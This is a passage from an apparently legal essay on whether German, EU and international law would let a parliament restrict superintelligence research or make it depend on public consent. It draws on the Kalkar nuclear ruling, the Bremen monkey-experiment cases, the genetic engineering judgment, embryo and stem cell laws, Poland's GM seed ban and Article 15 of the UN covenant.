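Both sides of the nuclear debate have since used the ruling. Nuklearia, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, cites the passage on practical reason in its flyer *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018) and accuses parliament of abandoning that standard when it decided to close Germany's nuclear power stations. But the Bundesverfassungsgericht had already ruled that parliament could treat the Fukushima accident as a reason to speed up the exit even without new findings about the danger of German reactors, according to the official summary of its judgment, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016). So parliament may accept a small risk of catastrophe and later reverse that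 decision.

Parliament may have less freedom to refuse the risks of superintelligence than it had with nuclear power. The power companies relied mainly on the right to property, which ordinary laws can limit, whereas a laboratory would rely on freedom of research, which has no limitation clause. In its 2010 ruling on genetic engineering, the court did allow the legislature generous discretion over uncertain risks even where research was affected, but those rules burdened research far less than a ban would. The Kalkar decision also gives researchers some support, because the court stressed that the reactor was only a prototype, meant to prepare a later decision about industrial use. A developer could say the same about an experimental model. Critics of AI development would reply that a superintelligence, unlike a prototype reactor, could copy itself onto other computers, so running the experiment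 might itself be the irreversible decision.

### Is public disapproval enough?

If only constitutional values can justify restricting research, public disapproval alone should not be enough. The main reason is that a statute normally has majority support. If the majority's dislike of a project were itself a constitutional value, that support would justify any ban, and Article 5(3) would protect research only until a majority wanted to stop it.

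Public disapproval often reflects a concern that can justify a restriction. If people oppose an experiment because they fear for their children's health, Article 2(2) covers their concern. The state can then rely on health, but it has to explain the danger and can't cite a poll instead. A court can check whether the restriction helps.

The dispute over "civil clauses", with which some German universities renounce military research, shows how hard it can be to separate a value from a preference. Horn (2012), in *Wissenschaft folgt dem Freiheitsgebot*, describes the aim as stopping any research that could have a military use, and opposes the clauses because they leave less room for free research. Supporters can point to the Basic Law's commitment to peace, including its ban on preparing a war of aggression. But the Basic Law also provides for armed forces to defend the country, so peace can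 hardly justify excluding everything an army might use. The remaining objection is a moral one that many people, but not all, share.

Defenders of a popular veto can still rely on democracy as a constitutional principle. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic state and derives all state authority from the people. They can argue that if scientific freedom has to be balanced against other constitutional values, self-government should be one of them. Kalkar gives this argument some support. The court sent the nuclear question to parliament because of its effect on everyone's life, and superintelligence could change people's lives far more than a reactor.

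But in Kalkar, in a passage Kommers includes, the court also rejects the idea that the principle of democracy gives parliament a monopoly on decisions. Article 20 distributes the people's authority among legislative, executive and judicial bodies and binds the legislature to the constitutional order, which includes Article 5(3). Democracy in this sense determines who may decide and by what procedure, but it doesn't give the majority's preference extra weight. The 1973 judges accepted democratic participation in universities but limited its effect on research. The dissenters would probably have left more to parliament, but their disagreement was about how to organise public universities.

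A narrower version of the democratic argument is more promising. Some research might damage the conditions on which democracy depends. For instance, the state could restrict an experiment that secretly manipulated voters before an election, in order to protect the free elections that Article 38 guarantees. Likewise, parliament might restrict research on superintelligence because superintelligence could take control away from elected institutions, and after Kalkar it wouldn't have to wait for proof. This would be a constitutional reason for the restriction, but it would depend on the danger rather than on public opinion. A ban would lose its justification if the danger disappeared, even if most people still wanted it, and the duty to protect could still require the state to act if the danger remained but the public became enthusiastic about superintelligence.

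## What happened when Bremen's parliament voted to end monkey experiments?

A dispute in Bremen, a city-state in northern Germany, shows how courts treat public disapproval when an authority uses it to stop research. The state parliament voted in 2007 to phase out a neuroscientist's experiments on macaques, and the responsible authority refused him a new permit the following year. He went to court and was still experimenting in 2026.

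### The vote and the refusal

The neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter has worked at the University of Bremen since 1997 and studies how the brain handles perception, attention and memory. The city's administrative court describes his methods in its judgment (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2010). The researchers anaesthetise a macaque, fix a metal bolt to its skull and implant small cylinders through which they can later insert electrodes into its brain. The animal then sits in a chair with its head held still and solves visual tasks. On working days it gets fluid only as a reward for these tasks, but each session continues until it no longer wants to drink. The experiments may last several years, after which the researchers kill the animal and examine its brain.

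The federal Animal Welfare Act requires a permit for experiments on vertebrates. Kreiter had held temporary permits since 1998, and the latest would expire at the end of November 2008. His experiments had been controversial from the start, and in March 2007 the governing Social Democrats and Christian Democrats proposed an orderly exit from invasive experiments on macaques. Parliament adopted the motion on 22 March with a Green amendment that set 2008 as the target year. That June, a new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens promised to carry out the decision.

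The vote was only a resolution that stated a political aim and asked the state government to report on how to achieve it. A state parliament can't override a federal act in any case. The report was supposed to draw on an expert commission, but the commission's four specialists praised the quality of Kreiter's research and found that non-invasive methods could not answer his questions.

In June 2008 Kreiter applied for a new permit covering another 21 macaques and 75 rats. The advisory commission on animal experiments split three to three, and its chair broke the tie in favour of a permit with conditions. The authority refused the permit anyway on 15 October. It thought that the animals would suffer much more than Kreiter had estimated, and that basic research with little prospect of application could not justify such suffering.

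Changed public values were also part of the argument, and Kreiter complained about this as soon as the authority announced that it intended to refuse. When he lodged a formal objection, the health senator, a minister in the state government, rejected it in August 2009 and again referred to society's changed moral views. But she conceded that the research was of considerable importance and that nothing could replace the macaques. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the experiments were ethically acceptable. Kreiter sued, and interim court orders allowed him to continue the experiments.

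### The judgment of 28 May 2010

The administrative court started with the 2002 amendment that added animals to Article 20a of the Basic Law. It held that the amendment gave animal welfare, in principle, the same rank as scientific freedom, which removed earlier doubts about whether the state could require researchers to apply for a permit.

But Article 20a is vague, and the court concluded that the legislature must work out what it requires. Authorities and judges have to apply the Animal Welfare Act as it stands and can't use Article 20a to override the act's clear rules. For example, they can't treat basic research as less worthy than medical research, because the act treats the two equally.

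The court next considered what kind of permit Kreiter needed. Under the act, the authority could grant one "only if" certain conditions were met. Bremen took this to mean that the permit was a discretionary exemption. The court held that it was an entitlement licence, because freedom of research would otherwise depend on the authority's discretion.

There was also evidence that the federal legislature had not wanted a discretionary exemption. In the 1980s the Social Democrats had proposed a law under which animal experiments would be "forbidden in principle", but their bill failed. The act did use that phrase for experiments to develop tobacco products, so its drafters evidently could have written a general ban of that kind. The 2002 amendment had not changed the nature of the permit, because the legislature itself still had to draw the line between research and animal welfare.

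One condition for a permit was that the animals' expected suffering had to be "ethically justifiable" in view of the experiment's purpose. The court treated this phrase as a legal test, though it was the most obvious place for public morality to enter the decision. The test was equivalent to the last step of the proportionality test, in which the authority weighs the suffering against the importance of the research. The act set no absolute limit on suffering, and even severe and prolonged suffering could be lawful if the results were likely to be of outstanding importance.

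The authority had made mistakes on both sides of this comparison. Its experts had used general questionnaires to assess the monkeys' suffering, without seeing the animals or the laboratory's records. A vet who examined the monkeys every month had collected about 20,000 data points, which the authority apparently ignored. Two days before the hearing, the authority issued a supplementary decision denying that the research was of outstanding importance, without consulting an expert.

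The court then rejected the argument from public values, for two reasons. Convictions outside the law are hard to define and keep changing, so they don't give researchers a sufficiently definite rule. Opinion polls also can't show that a decision is ethically right. The court held that if society's values have changed, the legislature must address the change and, if necessary, amend the act. Officials who apply the act may not do this in its place.

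I find the first reason stronger than the second. Someone can want the public to decide because people are entitled to decide what happens in their society, without believing that polls reveal moral truth. The court's better answer is that the public had already decided, through the federal parliament, that such experiments could be lawful. A poll or a resolution in one of Germany's sixteen states can't replace that decision. The holding therefore protects the national legislature as well as the scientist.

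Some lawyers disagreed, including Hirt, Maisack and Moritz, who argued in their commentary on the act that the comparison should take citizens' ethical convictions into account. The wording gives this reading some support, since "ethically" would be an odd word for a purely technical comparison. But the court's reading doesn't remove ethics from the decision, because the legislature had already made the main ethical choices, including a ban on experiments to develop weapons.

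The court accepted Kreiter's argument but did not grant him a permit. It annulled the refusal and ordered the authority to decide again, because nobody had properly established how much the animals suffered or how important the research was. It considered relying on the authority's 2005 approval of similar experiments, but thought research and animal welfare were both too important for such a shortcut.

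### The appeals

The case went to Bremen's higher administrative court. *Berufungsverhandlung im Prozess gegen die Universität Bremen*, a critical account of the appeal hearing, mentions that the file had about 3,000 pages and that presenting the facts alone took well over an hour.

On 11 December 2012, the higher court agreed that "social morality" should not count in the comparison, according to a later order (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2024). It also settled the factual questions that the lower court had left open, finding from expert evidence that the experiments burdened the animals moderately at most and that the research was of high, perhaps even outstanding, importance. The period for which Kreiter wanted the permit had already passed, but the court still ruled on whether the experiments qualified because the same questions would arise with his next application.

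The judges fully reviewed the animals' suffering and the final comparison of that suffering with the experiments' scientific importance. But they checked only whether Kreiter's account of the importance was plausible, because they wanted to avoid imposing standards from outside science on a scientist. This limit significantly helped researchers and later became one of the main targets of criticism.

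On 20 January 2014, the Federal Administrative Court refused Bremen leave to appeal further. It explained that courts must normally review an authority's decision in full, and that only a statute can give the authority the last word. It saw no reason to give the authority the last word here, since judges were able to weigh an experiment's purpose against its effects on animals. *Basic research on primates in Bremen*, a summary by the German research ethics centre DRZE, concludes that the city would have been obliged to allow the experiments. The rector of the University of Bremen was pleased that the dispute had "at long last come to an end".

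### The second round

In 2021 the federal parliament changed the act after the European Commission objected to how Germany had implemented the EU directive on animal experiments. Authorities and courts may now fully examine how important the research is, instead of only checking whether the scientist's account is plausible. But the permit remained an entitlement licence, and parliament did not ban basic research on primates.

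Kreiter's last permit ran out on 30 November 2023. He had applied to continue for another five years with his 17 macaques and ten new ones. The advisory commission recommended approval, but the health senator refused on 13 November. She argued that the animals suffered severely, that the research would add little knowledge and that no clinical benefit was likely soon. She also again cited society's growing opposition to animal experiments.

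In its interim order of 17 April 2024, the administrative court again rejected the argument from public values. It asked whose values would count, since surveys of the world, Europe, Germany or only the region would probably give different results. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves the same question open. The court also pointed out that the legislature had not banned basic research on primates despite the polls the senator cited.

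The court accepted that the act's permit conditions express ethical choices, and that judges must consider the constitutional status of animal welfare when they interpret open terms such as "ethically justifiable". But animal welfare doesn't automatically prevail over research.

The court found serious problems with the expert reports that the senator's other arguments depended on. One expert on the animals' suffering was a managing director of an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, which gave Kreiter reason to doubt her impartiality. Another expert used a points system without explaining its scientific basis. The senator had not commissioned a report on the importance of the research, although the 2021 amendment had just given her the power to examine it.

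The court could not make a proper comparison on this evidence, so it considered the consequences of a wrong interim decision. If the experiments stopped, Kreiter would lose trained animals, comparable data, grants and staff. If they continued, the monkeys would be harmed, but most of them had already had the operations on their skulls. The court therefore let him keep using them. He could also buy the ten new macaques, train them and examine them non-invasively, but not operate on them. The judges based this restriction on Article 20a, so the 2002 amendment gave the new animals some protection.

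The senator commissioned further reports and rejected Kreiter's objection in May 2025. According to the court's summary, her decision now focused on the animals' suffering and the value of the research, which are lawful criteria. Kreiter sued in June and later asked for another interim order.

He largely won again on 2 March 2026. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026) criticised how the authority had obtained its report on the importance of the research. The expert had warned the authority that he had ethical reservations about studying general mental functions in living monkeys. An official replied that his assessment had met with "open ears", and the authority gave him the job. Someone, apparently at the authority, later highlighted passages about his ethical concerns in his draft, and the signed version no longer contained those concerns. The court inferred that the expert and the authority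 had agreed on the changes, although the file contained no record of this.

The authority had also failed to show him earlier reports that were more favourable to Kreiter. In an internal note from 2023, it had explained that it chose experts to include organisations critical of animal experiments, which would then feel heard and valued. An authority that can't cite a poll when deciding on a permit can still look for experts who will reach the popular conclusion, and a court may not notice unless it sees the correspondence.

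The new order kept the ban on operating on new animals. The order lasts until five months after the administrative court's judgment in the main action reaches the parties, unless the refusal becomes final earlier. That action was still pending in March 2026, according to the court's press release, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026). The interim orders let Kreiter continue while the court decides whether he is entitled to the permit he applied for in 2023.

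### The animal-welfare objections

Opponents dispute the finding that the monkeys suffer only moderately. The campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments cites internal official documents about Jara, a monkey used in similar experiments in Baden-Württemberg. The documents describe around 20 drill holes in her skull, puncture wounds in her brain and inflammation. The group argues that this kind of research makes such injuries unavoidable. One animal in another laboratory can't show what happens in Bremen, but the judges there have not dismissed the concern. In 2024 they noted that the EU directive lists opening the skull as an example of a moderate burden, so repeated operations might amount to a severe one. The 2012 ruling came before Germany had implemented the directive.

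A related complaint is that the comparison favours basic research because the suffering is certain and the benefit is not. The same group, called Ärzte gegen Tierversuche in German, argues that the benefit must outweigh the harm even when scientists seek knowledge for its own sake. The administrative court partly agreed in 2024, holding that animal experiments need at least a possible benefit for people, animals or the environment. But it refused to require a clinical use within a fixed period, because nobody can normally predict the uses of basic research. That refusal seems right to me, although it makes a claim of future benefit very hard to disprove.

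The group also says the Federal Administrative Court gave animal welfare less weight than freedom of research. *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU* goes further, claiming the court held that authorities weren't entitled to assess the ethics of an experiment at all. That overstates the ruling. As the administrative court describes it, authorities could assess the ethics, but judges could correct them. The critics had a better case about the scientific importance of experiments, which even the judges had checked only for plausibility. The 2021 amendment gave the critics much of what they wanted on this point.

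Opponents in Bremen could also object that the court's advice to change the statute is of little use to them. Their state parliament had voted to end the experiments, but only the federal parliament could change the act, and Bremen's voters are a tiny minority of the federal electorate. The obvious reply is that a national rule keeps researchers' rights from depending on which city they work in or whether their work happens to attract publicity. Raspé notes in *Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit im Lichte des Art. 20a GG*, a commentary on the 2012 ruling, that German laboratories used about 2.8 million vertebrates and cephalopods a year, mostly without public attention, whereas a few dozen monkeys in Bremen became a political issue.

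### How far the rulings reach

The Bremen courts stopped an authority from refusing a permit for reasons outside the statute. They did not strike down any national law or have to decide whether the federal parliament could ban basic research on primates. Researchers could challenge such a ban under Article 5(3), but parliament could defend it by citing the constitutional status of animal welfare. The case therefore provides a stronger argument against an official's refusing an AI company a permit because of polls than against a federal statute that requires public consent.

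A statute with a precise consent requirement would also avoid some of the problems the courts identified, because an authority that refused a permit when support was too low would be applying the law instead of adding to it. But the researcher could still ask which constitutional value justified the requirement. The Bremen courts did not have to answer that question because no such requirement existed.

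An entitlement licence also does not guarantee that the researcher will win. In August 2026 the administrative court in Cologne dismissed a claim by a Bonn professor who wanted to surgically join living mice for malaria vaccine research. Express' *Kölner Gericht trifft Entscheidung* (2026) reports that the experiments violated the Animal Welfare Act. An authority can therefore stop even medically promising research if it has good grounds under the statute.

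Bremen's parliament may still get the result it voted for. The university had 16 macaques left on 1 December 2026, when *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* (Schirrmeister, 2026) reported that the experiments would end with Kreiter's professorship. His departure could also end the lawsuit without a ruling on the permit, since the higher court decided a case that had already expired in 2012 partly because he planned to apply again. Freedom of research protected his project while he held the post, but it doesn't oblige a university to replace him with another scientist who experiments on monkeys.

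## Where has scientific freedom given way to safety rules in Germany and the EU?

Kreiter could continue his experiments because the Bremen authority had refused his permit on grounds not found in the statute. Researchers have fared worse when the legislature itself wrote the restriction. In Germany, a plant geneticist can owe a neighbour compensation even for a field trial that followed every rule, and a biologist who experiments on a human embryo can go to prison.

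### The challenge to the Genetic Engineering Act

The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 24 November 2010 on genetically modified crops. The state of Saxony-Anhalt, which has a large plant genetics institute at Gatersleben, brought the case under a procedure that lets a state government ask the court to review a federal law without showing that it has harmed anyone.

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 generally permits genetically modified crops. Amendments in 2004 and 2008 added conditions, and Saxony-Anhalt objected mainly to a public register, a duty of precaution and a liability rule.

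A scientist must notify a federal office at least three working days before releasing modified organisms in a field trial, and a farmer must do so three months before sowing. Anyone can then look up the organism, its altered traits and the exact plot in the online register. The office gives out names and addresses only to people who can show a legitimate interest, unless the grower's interest in secrecy outweighs it.

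The duty of precaution applies to modified crops that are approved for the market. Growers must avoid substantial interference with health, the environment and neighbouring farms, for example by choosing varieties that flower at a different time from their neighbours' crops. Trials with unapproved organisms follow the safety conditions in their own permits.

The liability rule worried researchers most. For example, if pollen from a trial reaches an organic farmer's maize and the farmer has to label the harvest as genetically modified or can no longer sell it as organic, the farmer can claim compensation even if the scientist took every customary precaution. If the pollen could have come from several fields and nobody can tell which, the users of those fields are jointly liable. For organisms without market approval, a barely detectable trace can be enough for a claim.

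According to Bickenbach's critical essay on the judgment, *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, Saxony-Anhalt argued that nobody could calculate the risk of having to pay damages and that insurers would probably not cover it. The state also feared that universities would give up field trials. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the rules restricted research, since this risk can affect which questions scientists ask, how large they make a trial and how they carry it out. The court therefore had to decide whether the restriction was justified.

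### The duty of care when science is unsettled

The Federal Constitutional Court held that, because science could not yet conclusively assess the long-term consequences of genetic engineering, the legislature had "a particular duty of care" and had to observe Article 20a on protecting the natural foundations of life. According to the official summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), this caution was needed because genetic engineering alters elementary structures of life, its consequences are hard or impossible to reverse, and modified material is difficult to contain once it is in the environment.

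This applies the precautionary principle, which lets the state act against serious possible harm before science has settled how likely that harm is. Bickenbach recounts that the court let the legislature assume that modified organisms carry a "basic risk", without empirical proof that they were dangerous. He contrasts this with the pharmacy ruling of 1958, in which the same court rejected a legislature's prediction because it lacked a factual basis.

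The ruling would help a legislature that wanted to restrict superintelligence, since expert disagreement about the danger would not be enough to defeat the law. But the danger in the crop case was based on the known facts that pollen travels and plants reproduce, and only the consequences were uncertain. A law on AI would need a comparable account of how a system could escape human control.

### Transparency as an aim in itself

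The court also held that the state may publish the sites merely to inform people, calling transparency "an independent and legitimate purpose of legislation". It reasoned that in a democratic society, information about where modified crops grow helps people form opinions. It added that public debate and society's involvement in environmental decisions protect individuals and make it easier to control what the state does. The judges also agreed that the register might make the public more willing to accept official decisions.

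Saxony-Anhalt objected that opponents would use the register to find fields and destroy them. The court answered that opponents had obstructed trials before the register existed, and that the police and criminal courts had to deal with such attacks. It considered keeping growers' names out of the public part of the register a workable compromise.

Under this part of the judgment, the public's role in research is to be informed and to argue. After notifying the federal office, a scientist can begin an authorised trial even if people living nearby object. The court justified the register's light burden on research by citing interests that the constitution protects, and did not say whether transparency alone could justify a heavier burden.

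A German law that required AI companies to enter their largest training runs in a partly public register would therefore have a good chance of being upheld. It could keep data centres' exact locations confidential, as the Genetic Engineering Act does with growers' names. Making each run depend on the public's reaction to the register would restrict research much more, and the judgment offers little support for that.

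### Why researchers got no exemption

The liability rule treated scientists like commercial growers, although only the scientists could invoke Article 5(3). The court acknowledged that research on modified plants usually serves health and the environment, and that some of it investigates the risks people fear. In such a trial, the scientist may need to observe how the plant spreads. EU law also requires developers to move from closed laboratories to small releases and then to the market, checking the results before each step, and nobody could complete that process without field trials.

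But the court observed that research on plants that have not yet been approved may be especially risky, because scientists may not yet know how the organism functions or what harm it causes, and nobody may be able to retrieve it. Parliament could therefore make researchers pay for the damage they caused to neighbours. The judges also considered the threat of liability useful because it encourages scientists to consider risks when they design an experiment.

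They were not persuaded that a compensation fund with public money would work as well. Such a fund would relieve growers of the costs they impose on others, and so weaken their incentive to prevent those costs.

Bickenbach thinks the court got the balance wrong. He accepts that neighbours need compensation, but says unlimited claims will in practice stop the research. His main objection is that the law restricts research because too little is known about modified organisms, while research is the only way to learn more. If scientists must show that a plant is harmless, he argues, the state should make that easier. He proposes a cap on damages or a solvent fund that would pay in the researcher's place.

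This objection is strong for small trials, where a cap would cost neighbours little and could make an informative experiment affordable. It is weaker when the experiment could itself cause the irreversible damage it is meant to study. AI developers face the same difficulty, because they may learn about dangerous abilities only by training a model that has them. A partial answer, based on the EU's step-by-step procedure for crops, is to permit limited experiments and make the next step depend on their results.

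The judgment also limits how far legislators can go. The court upheld the duty of precaution on the understanding that the law generally permits genetic engineering and does not require absolutely certain safeguards, a requirement that could amount to a ban. Bickenbach believes the liability rule amounted to a ban anyway. German field trials did almost cease within a few years, but vandalism and company withdrawals contributed, so the decline doesn't show how much the liability rule mattered. The court believed it was upholding conditions on lawful research, and it did not decide whether the state could have banned the trials altogether.

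### Embryos and stem cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 bans some research outright. Fertilising a human egg for any purpose other than pregnancy, or using an embryo outside the body for anything that doesn't serve its preservation, is punishable by up to three years in prison. Cloning a human being, altering the human germ line (the genes that people pass on to their descendants) and combining human embryos with animal ones are punishable by up to five years. Researchers can't apply for an exemption, however valuable the experiment might be.

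Experiments on embryos endanger nobody outside the laboratory, except perhaps people who might later be born from them. The ban on using embryos rests mainly on the moral view that an embryo is a human being in the earliest stage of life and that nobody may use it as material. Parliament linked this view to the constitution's protection of human dignity and the right to life. In its abortion rulings, the Federal Constitutional Court protected unborn life from the time an embryo implants in the womb and left open whether protection begins earlier. Embryos in a laboratory dish fall within that earlier period, so parliament answered a disputed constitutional question by statute, and the court has never ruled on its answer.

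Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of tissue, by destroying an embryo a few days old. The Act made this a crime in Germany but did not ban importing the cells, because they are not themselves embryos. When Oliver Brüstle, a Bonn neuroscientist, applied for a grant to work with imported cells in 2000, parliament had to decide whether to allow it.

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 generally bans importing and using human embryonic stem cells, but allows both for research under strict conditions. The project must pursue important scientific aims, and the researchers must first have tested their question as far as possible on animal cells or animals. The cells must come from embryos that fertility clinics created for a pregnancy and no longer needed, and nobody may have paid for the embryos.

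The cells also had to exist before 1 January 2002. This cut-off date was meant to prevent German demand from causing the destruction of embryos abroad. Nothing a German laboratory did after the date could have caused the destruction of an embryo before it. But the permitted cells aged, and many were contaminated with animal material, so researchers asked for newer ones. In April 2008, parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007 by 346 votes to 228, with members free to vote against their party. Opponents objected that laboratories abroad could now expect another change and produce cells for German customers. Supporters replied that the new date was also in the past, so it created no demand by itself.

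The Robert Koch Institute, a federal public health agency, decides on applications. It first gets an opinion from a commission of nine experts in biology, medicine, ethics and theology, and must give written reasons if it departs from that opinion. It has approved well over a hundred applications since 2002.

The Act forbids the work in principle, but the institute must approve a project that meets the conditions, so the permit is an entitlement licence. A legislature could copy this structure for superintelligence by forbidding its development and listing the conditions under which an authority must permit it. However, the conditions for stem cells all concern the project and the origin of the cells, and a laboratory has far more control over these than over its public support.

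The date change also illustrates the Bremen court's instruction that officials leave changes in public values to the legislature. Members of parliament debated a moral question, changed the date and answered to voters for it, while the institute kept applying the criteria in the statute.

### Review of security-relevant research

German law regulates laboratory safety through detailed statutes but has only a few scattered rules on the deliberate misuse of research results by others. Specialists call protection against accidents biosafety and protection against deliberate misuse biosecurity. *Biosicherheit und Forschungsfreiheit*, by Würtenberger and Tanneberger, explains that the distinction depends on the cause of the feared release.

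Research bodies have filled much of this gap. In November 2022, a joint committee of the German Research Foundation (the main public funder of research) and the Leopoldina (the national academy of sciences) adopted recommendations, which Löwisch and Anselment (2023) describe in *Beschäftigungsverbot für Wissenschaftler aus Risikostaaten?*. The committee is most concerned about work whose results others could directly misuse to seriously harm interests such as life, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Its examples include viruses and toxins, but also autonomous robots that could lead to intelligent weapons, and information technology that could help a state monitor and repress people.

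Researchers are supposed to consider how their work could be misused and reduce the risk. Their institutions should take security measures, choose staff and partners carefully, and sometimes avoid partners from particular countries. Many universities have set up ethics committees that advise on difficult projects. If a computer scientist wanted to publish a method for finding weaknesses in power grids, for instance, the committee might suggest warning the operators first or leaving out some details, but it normally couldn't forbid publication.

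Research relies on self-regulation partly because misuse is hard to define in a statute. Almost any useful result can help someone do harm, and a law broad enough to catch every case would burden much harmless work. The damage would also be caused by someone other than the scientist. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a legal duty to consult a national commission before starting especially worrying research in the life sciences, but parliament did not enact it. The United States has gone further by restricting federal funding for some pathogen research.

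Self-regulation must comply with the law. Löwisch and Anselment conclude that a German institute can't reject an applicant from another EU country because of nationality alone, even for security reasons. It needs concrete evidence about the applicant, such as earlier work or membership of a particular organisation.

Export rules can also impose binding limits on research for security reasons. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld the government's demand that virologists obtain an export licence before publishing a bird flu experiment. An appeal court annulled the ruling two years later on procedural grounds, without settling whether such a paper needs a licence.

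Self-regulation interferes less with scientific freedom than a statute would, but it works only if researchers and their employers cooperate. Universities have reason to cooperate because they depend on public funders and on their reputation among other scientists. A private AI company that pays for its own work has less reason to follow a committee's advice, so a government worried about superintelligence could hardly rely on self-regulation alone.

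### Poland's ban on genetically modified seed

Poland made the best-known attempt in EU law to defend a ban with public opinion. A 2006 amendment to its seed law forbade the sale of all genetically modified seed and kept modified varieties out of the national seed catalogue. A 2001 EU directive prohibits member states from blocking modified products that have passed its safety assessment. A state may suspend an individual product if new evidence suggests it is dangerous, but the Polish law banned the entire category. The European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

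Poland first told the Commission that Poles feared for their health and the environment, and that it would be unethical to introduce rules that most of them opposed. It cited the regional assemblies' unanimous votes to keep their territories free of modified crops as proof that the ban reflected public morality. In court, Poland relied entirely on religion and ethics. It described a Christian view of life that opposes turning living organisms into commercial products, and argued that a parliament full of members from parties with Catholic values had naturally acted on that view.

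The CJEU ruled against Poland in *Commission of the European Communities v Republic of Poland* (2009) because Poland had failed to prove that its law really pursued an ethical aim. The court did not decide whether a state may ever justify such a ban on ethical grounds.

The fears and the regional votes didn't prove a moral purpose, because Poland was using public morality to raise concerns about health and the environment, which the directive already covered. The CJEU held that a state can't rely in this way on "the views of a section of public opinion" to challenge common EU rules on its own. The religious arguments came too late to be convincing, since Poland had argued mainly about danger before the case reached the court. A general presumption about how Catholic politicians think didn't show why they had passed the law.

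Even the national majority that Poland claimed can be called "a section", because Poles are a minority in the EU. As in the Bremen case, the majority in one territory couldn't override a decision made at a higher level. The judgment was also about selling seed and did not discuss freedom of research. Its lesson for AI legislators is mainly about evidence. If a parliament wants to ban superintelligence for moral reasons, it should put those reasons on record when it passes the law, because a court may not believe a government that first cites danger and raises ethical objections only after someone sues.

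### The opt-out from cultivation

In 2015, six years after the judgment, an EU directive gave national governments much of what Poland had wanted. A member state can now ask, without giving a reason, for its territory to be excluded from the area where farmers may grow a particular modified crop. If the company that holds the EU authorisation does not object within 30 days, the Commission records the change and growing the crop there becomes illegal. If the company objects, the state can still impose a ban, but must justify it, for example by citing its policy on farming or land use.

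An Italian farmer challenged this procedure after the authorities fined him for planting genetically modified maize and ordered him to destroy it. According to the CJEU's press release *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026), the court upheld the procedure on 5 February. The court gave the EU legislature broad discretion because growing modified crops has political, economic and social effects as well as technical ones.

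This result depended on the company's silence, which the CJEU treated as tacit consent. Italy therefore did not have to justify the ban and had not interfered with the freedom to conduct a business. The farmer had never consented, but the procedure did not require his consent. The ban also left people free to import and buy products containing the maize.

The rule that lets member states opt out of growing genetically modified crops is the closest that EU law comes to a popular veto over a technology. A government can use it to respond to voters who dislike the crops without claiming that they are dangerous. If a similar rule applied to AI, a company whose main project was at stake would almost certainly object, and the state would then have to give reasons. The opt-out is also aimed at commercial growing. The preamble to the 2015 directive states that national bans should not prevent biotechnology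 research carried out with proper safety measures, and Germany exempted research when it opted out. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, stopped commercial cultivation through a moratorium that its voters approved.

### Danger and moral objection

The Genetic Engineering Act and the review of security-relevant research respond mainly to danger, while the embryo and stem cell laws rest mainly on moral objection. Poland cited danger first and then morality. A state that uses the opt-out does not have to cite either unless the company objects.

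The strictest restriction on research is moral. Geneticists can carry out risky trials if they accept the conditions and pay for any damage, but destroying an embryo for research is illegal whatever the safeguards. This complicates the view that German law lets the state restrict science only when it is dangerous. Critics of that law can also argue that a parliament might describe any widespread moral objection as a matter of human dignity.

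But the embryo laws protect a particular being that may have rights of its own. Opponents of superintelligence who rely on dignity would have to explain whose dignity the research violates. They might point to people such a system could manipulate or rule over, but that would again be an argument about danger.

| Case | Restriction | Constitutional or legal ground | Who decides | Does it expire? |
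|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic Engineering Act | Public register, precautions and liability without fault | Life and health, property, freedom of occupation, natural foundations of life | Parliament sets the rules; authorities and courts apply them | No |
| Embryo Protection Act | Criminal ban on research that uses up embryos, and on cloning | Human dignity and the right to life | Parliament; no authority can grant an exemption | No |
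| Stem Cell Act | Ban on importing and using embryonic stem cells, with permits for research | Human dignity and the right to life, balanced against freedom of research | Robert Koch Institute, after an expert commission's opinion | No; the cells must date from before 1 May 2007 |
| Security-relevant research | Recommended risk checks, security measures and limits on cooperation | Mostly self-regulation, to protect life, freedom and other interests from misuse | Researchers and their institutions, with advice from ethics committees | No |
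| Polish seed law | Ban on selling and listing modified seed | Public morality, which Poland failed to prove | Polish parliament, subject to EU law | No end date, but the CJEU found it unlawful in 2009 |
| EU cultivation opt-out | National or regional ban on growing a modified crop | None needed unless the authorisation holder objects | The member state; the Commission records the change | No, but the state can ask to end it |

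## Does the international right to science forbid a popular veto?

Article 15 of the United Nations covenant on economic, social and cultural rights contains the right to science, and Article 4 sets out when a state may limit it. Kinzelbach (2024), in *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*, counts 171 states that have ratified the covenant, out of 193 UN members. Lawyers disagree about whether a public say over research threatens the right to science or is part of it.

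### Article 15 and its limits

The first paragraph of Article 15 gives everyone a right to participate in cultural life, a right to benefit from scientific progress and its practical uses, and protection for their interests in their own scientific, literary or artistic work. The second requires states to take steps to conserve, develop and spread science and culture. The third commits them to respecting "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity", and in the fourth they recognise the benefits of international contacts and cooperation.

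An AI researcher challenging a public-consent condition would rely mainly on the third paragraph. The government could cite the first in reply, because "everyone" includes people who aren't scientists, and a right to enjoy the benefits of science doesn't obviously include a right to expose other people to its dangers.

The German right to research has no limitation clause, but the covenant has one that covers all its rights. Article 4 lets a state restrict them only by law, only in ways compatible with their nature, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". In *Look before you leap*, Donders and Plozza (2023) explain that such a law must also be accessible and foreseeable. A statute that banned superintelligence until 60% of survey respondents approved would be accessible, but a laboratory couldn't foresee when its work would become legal.

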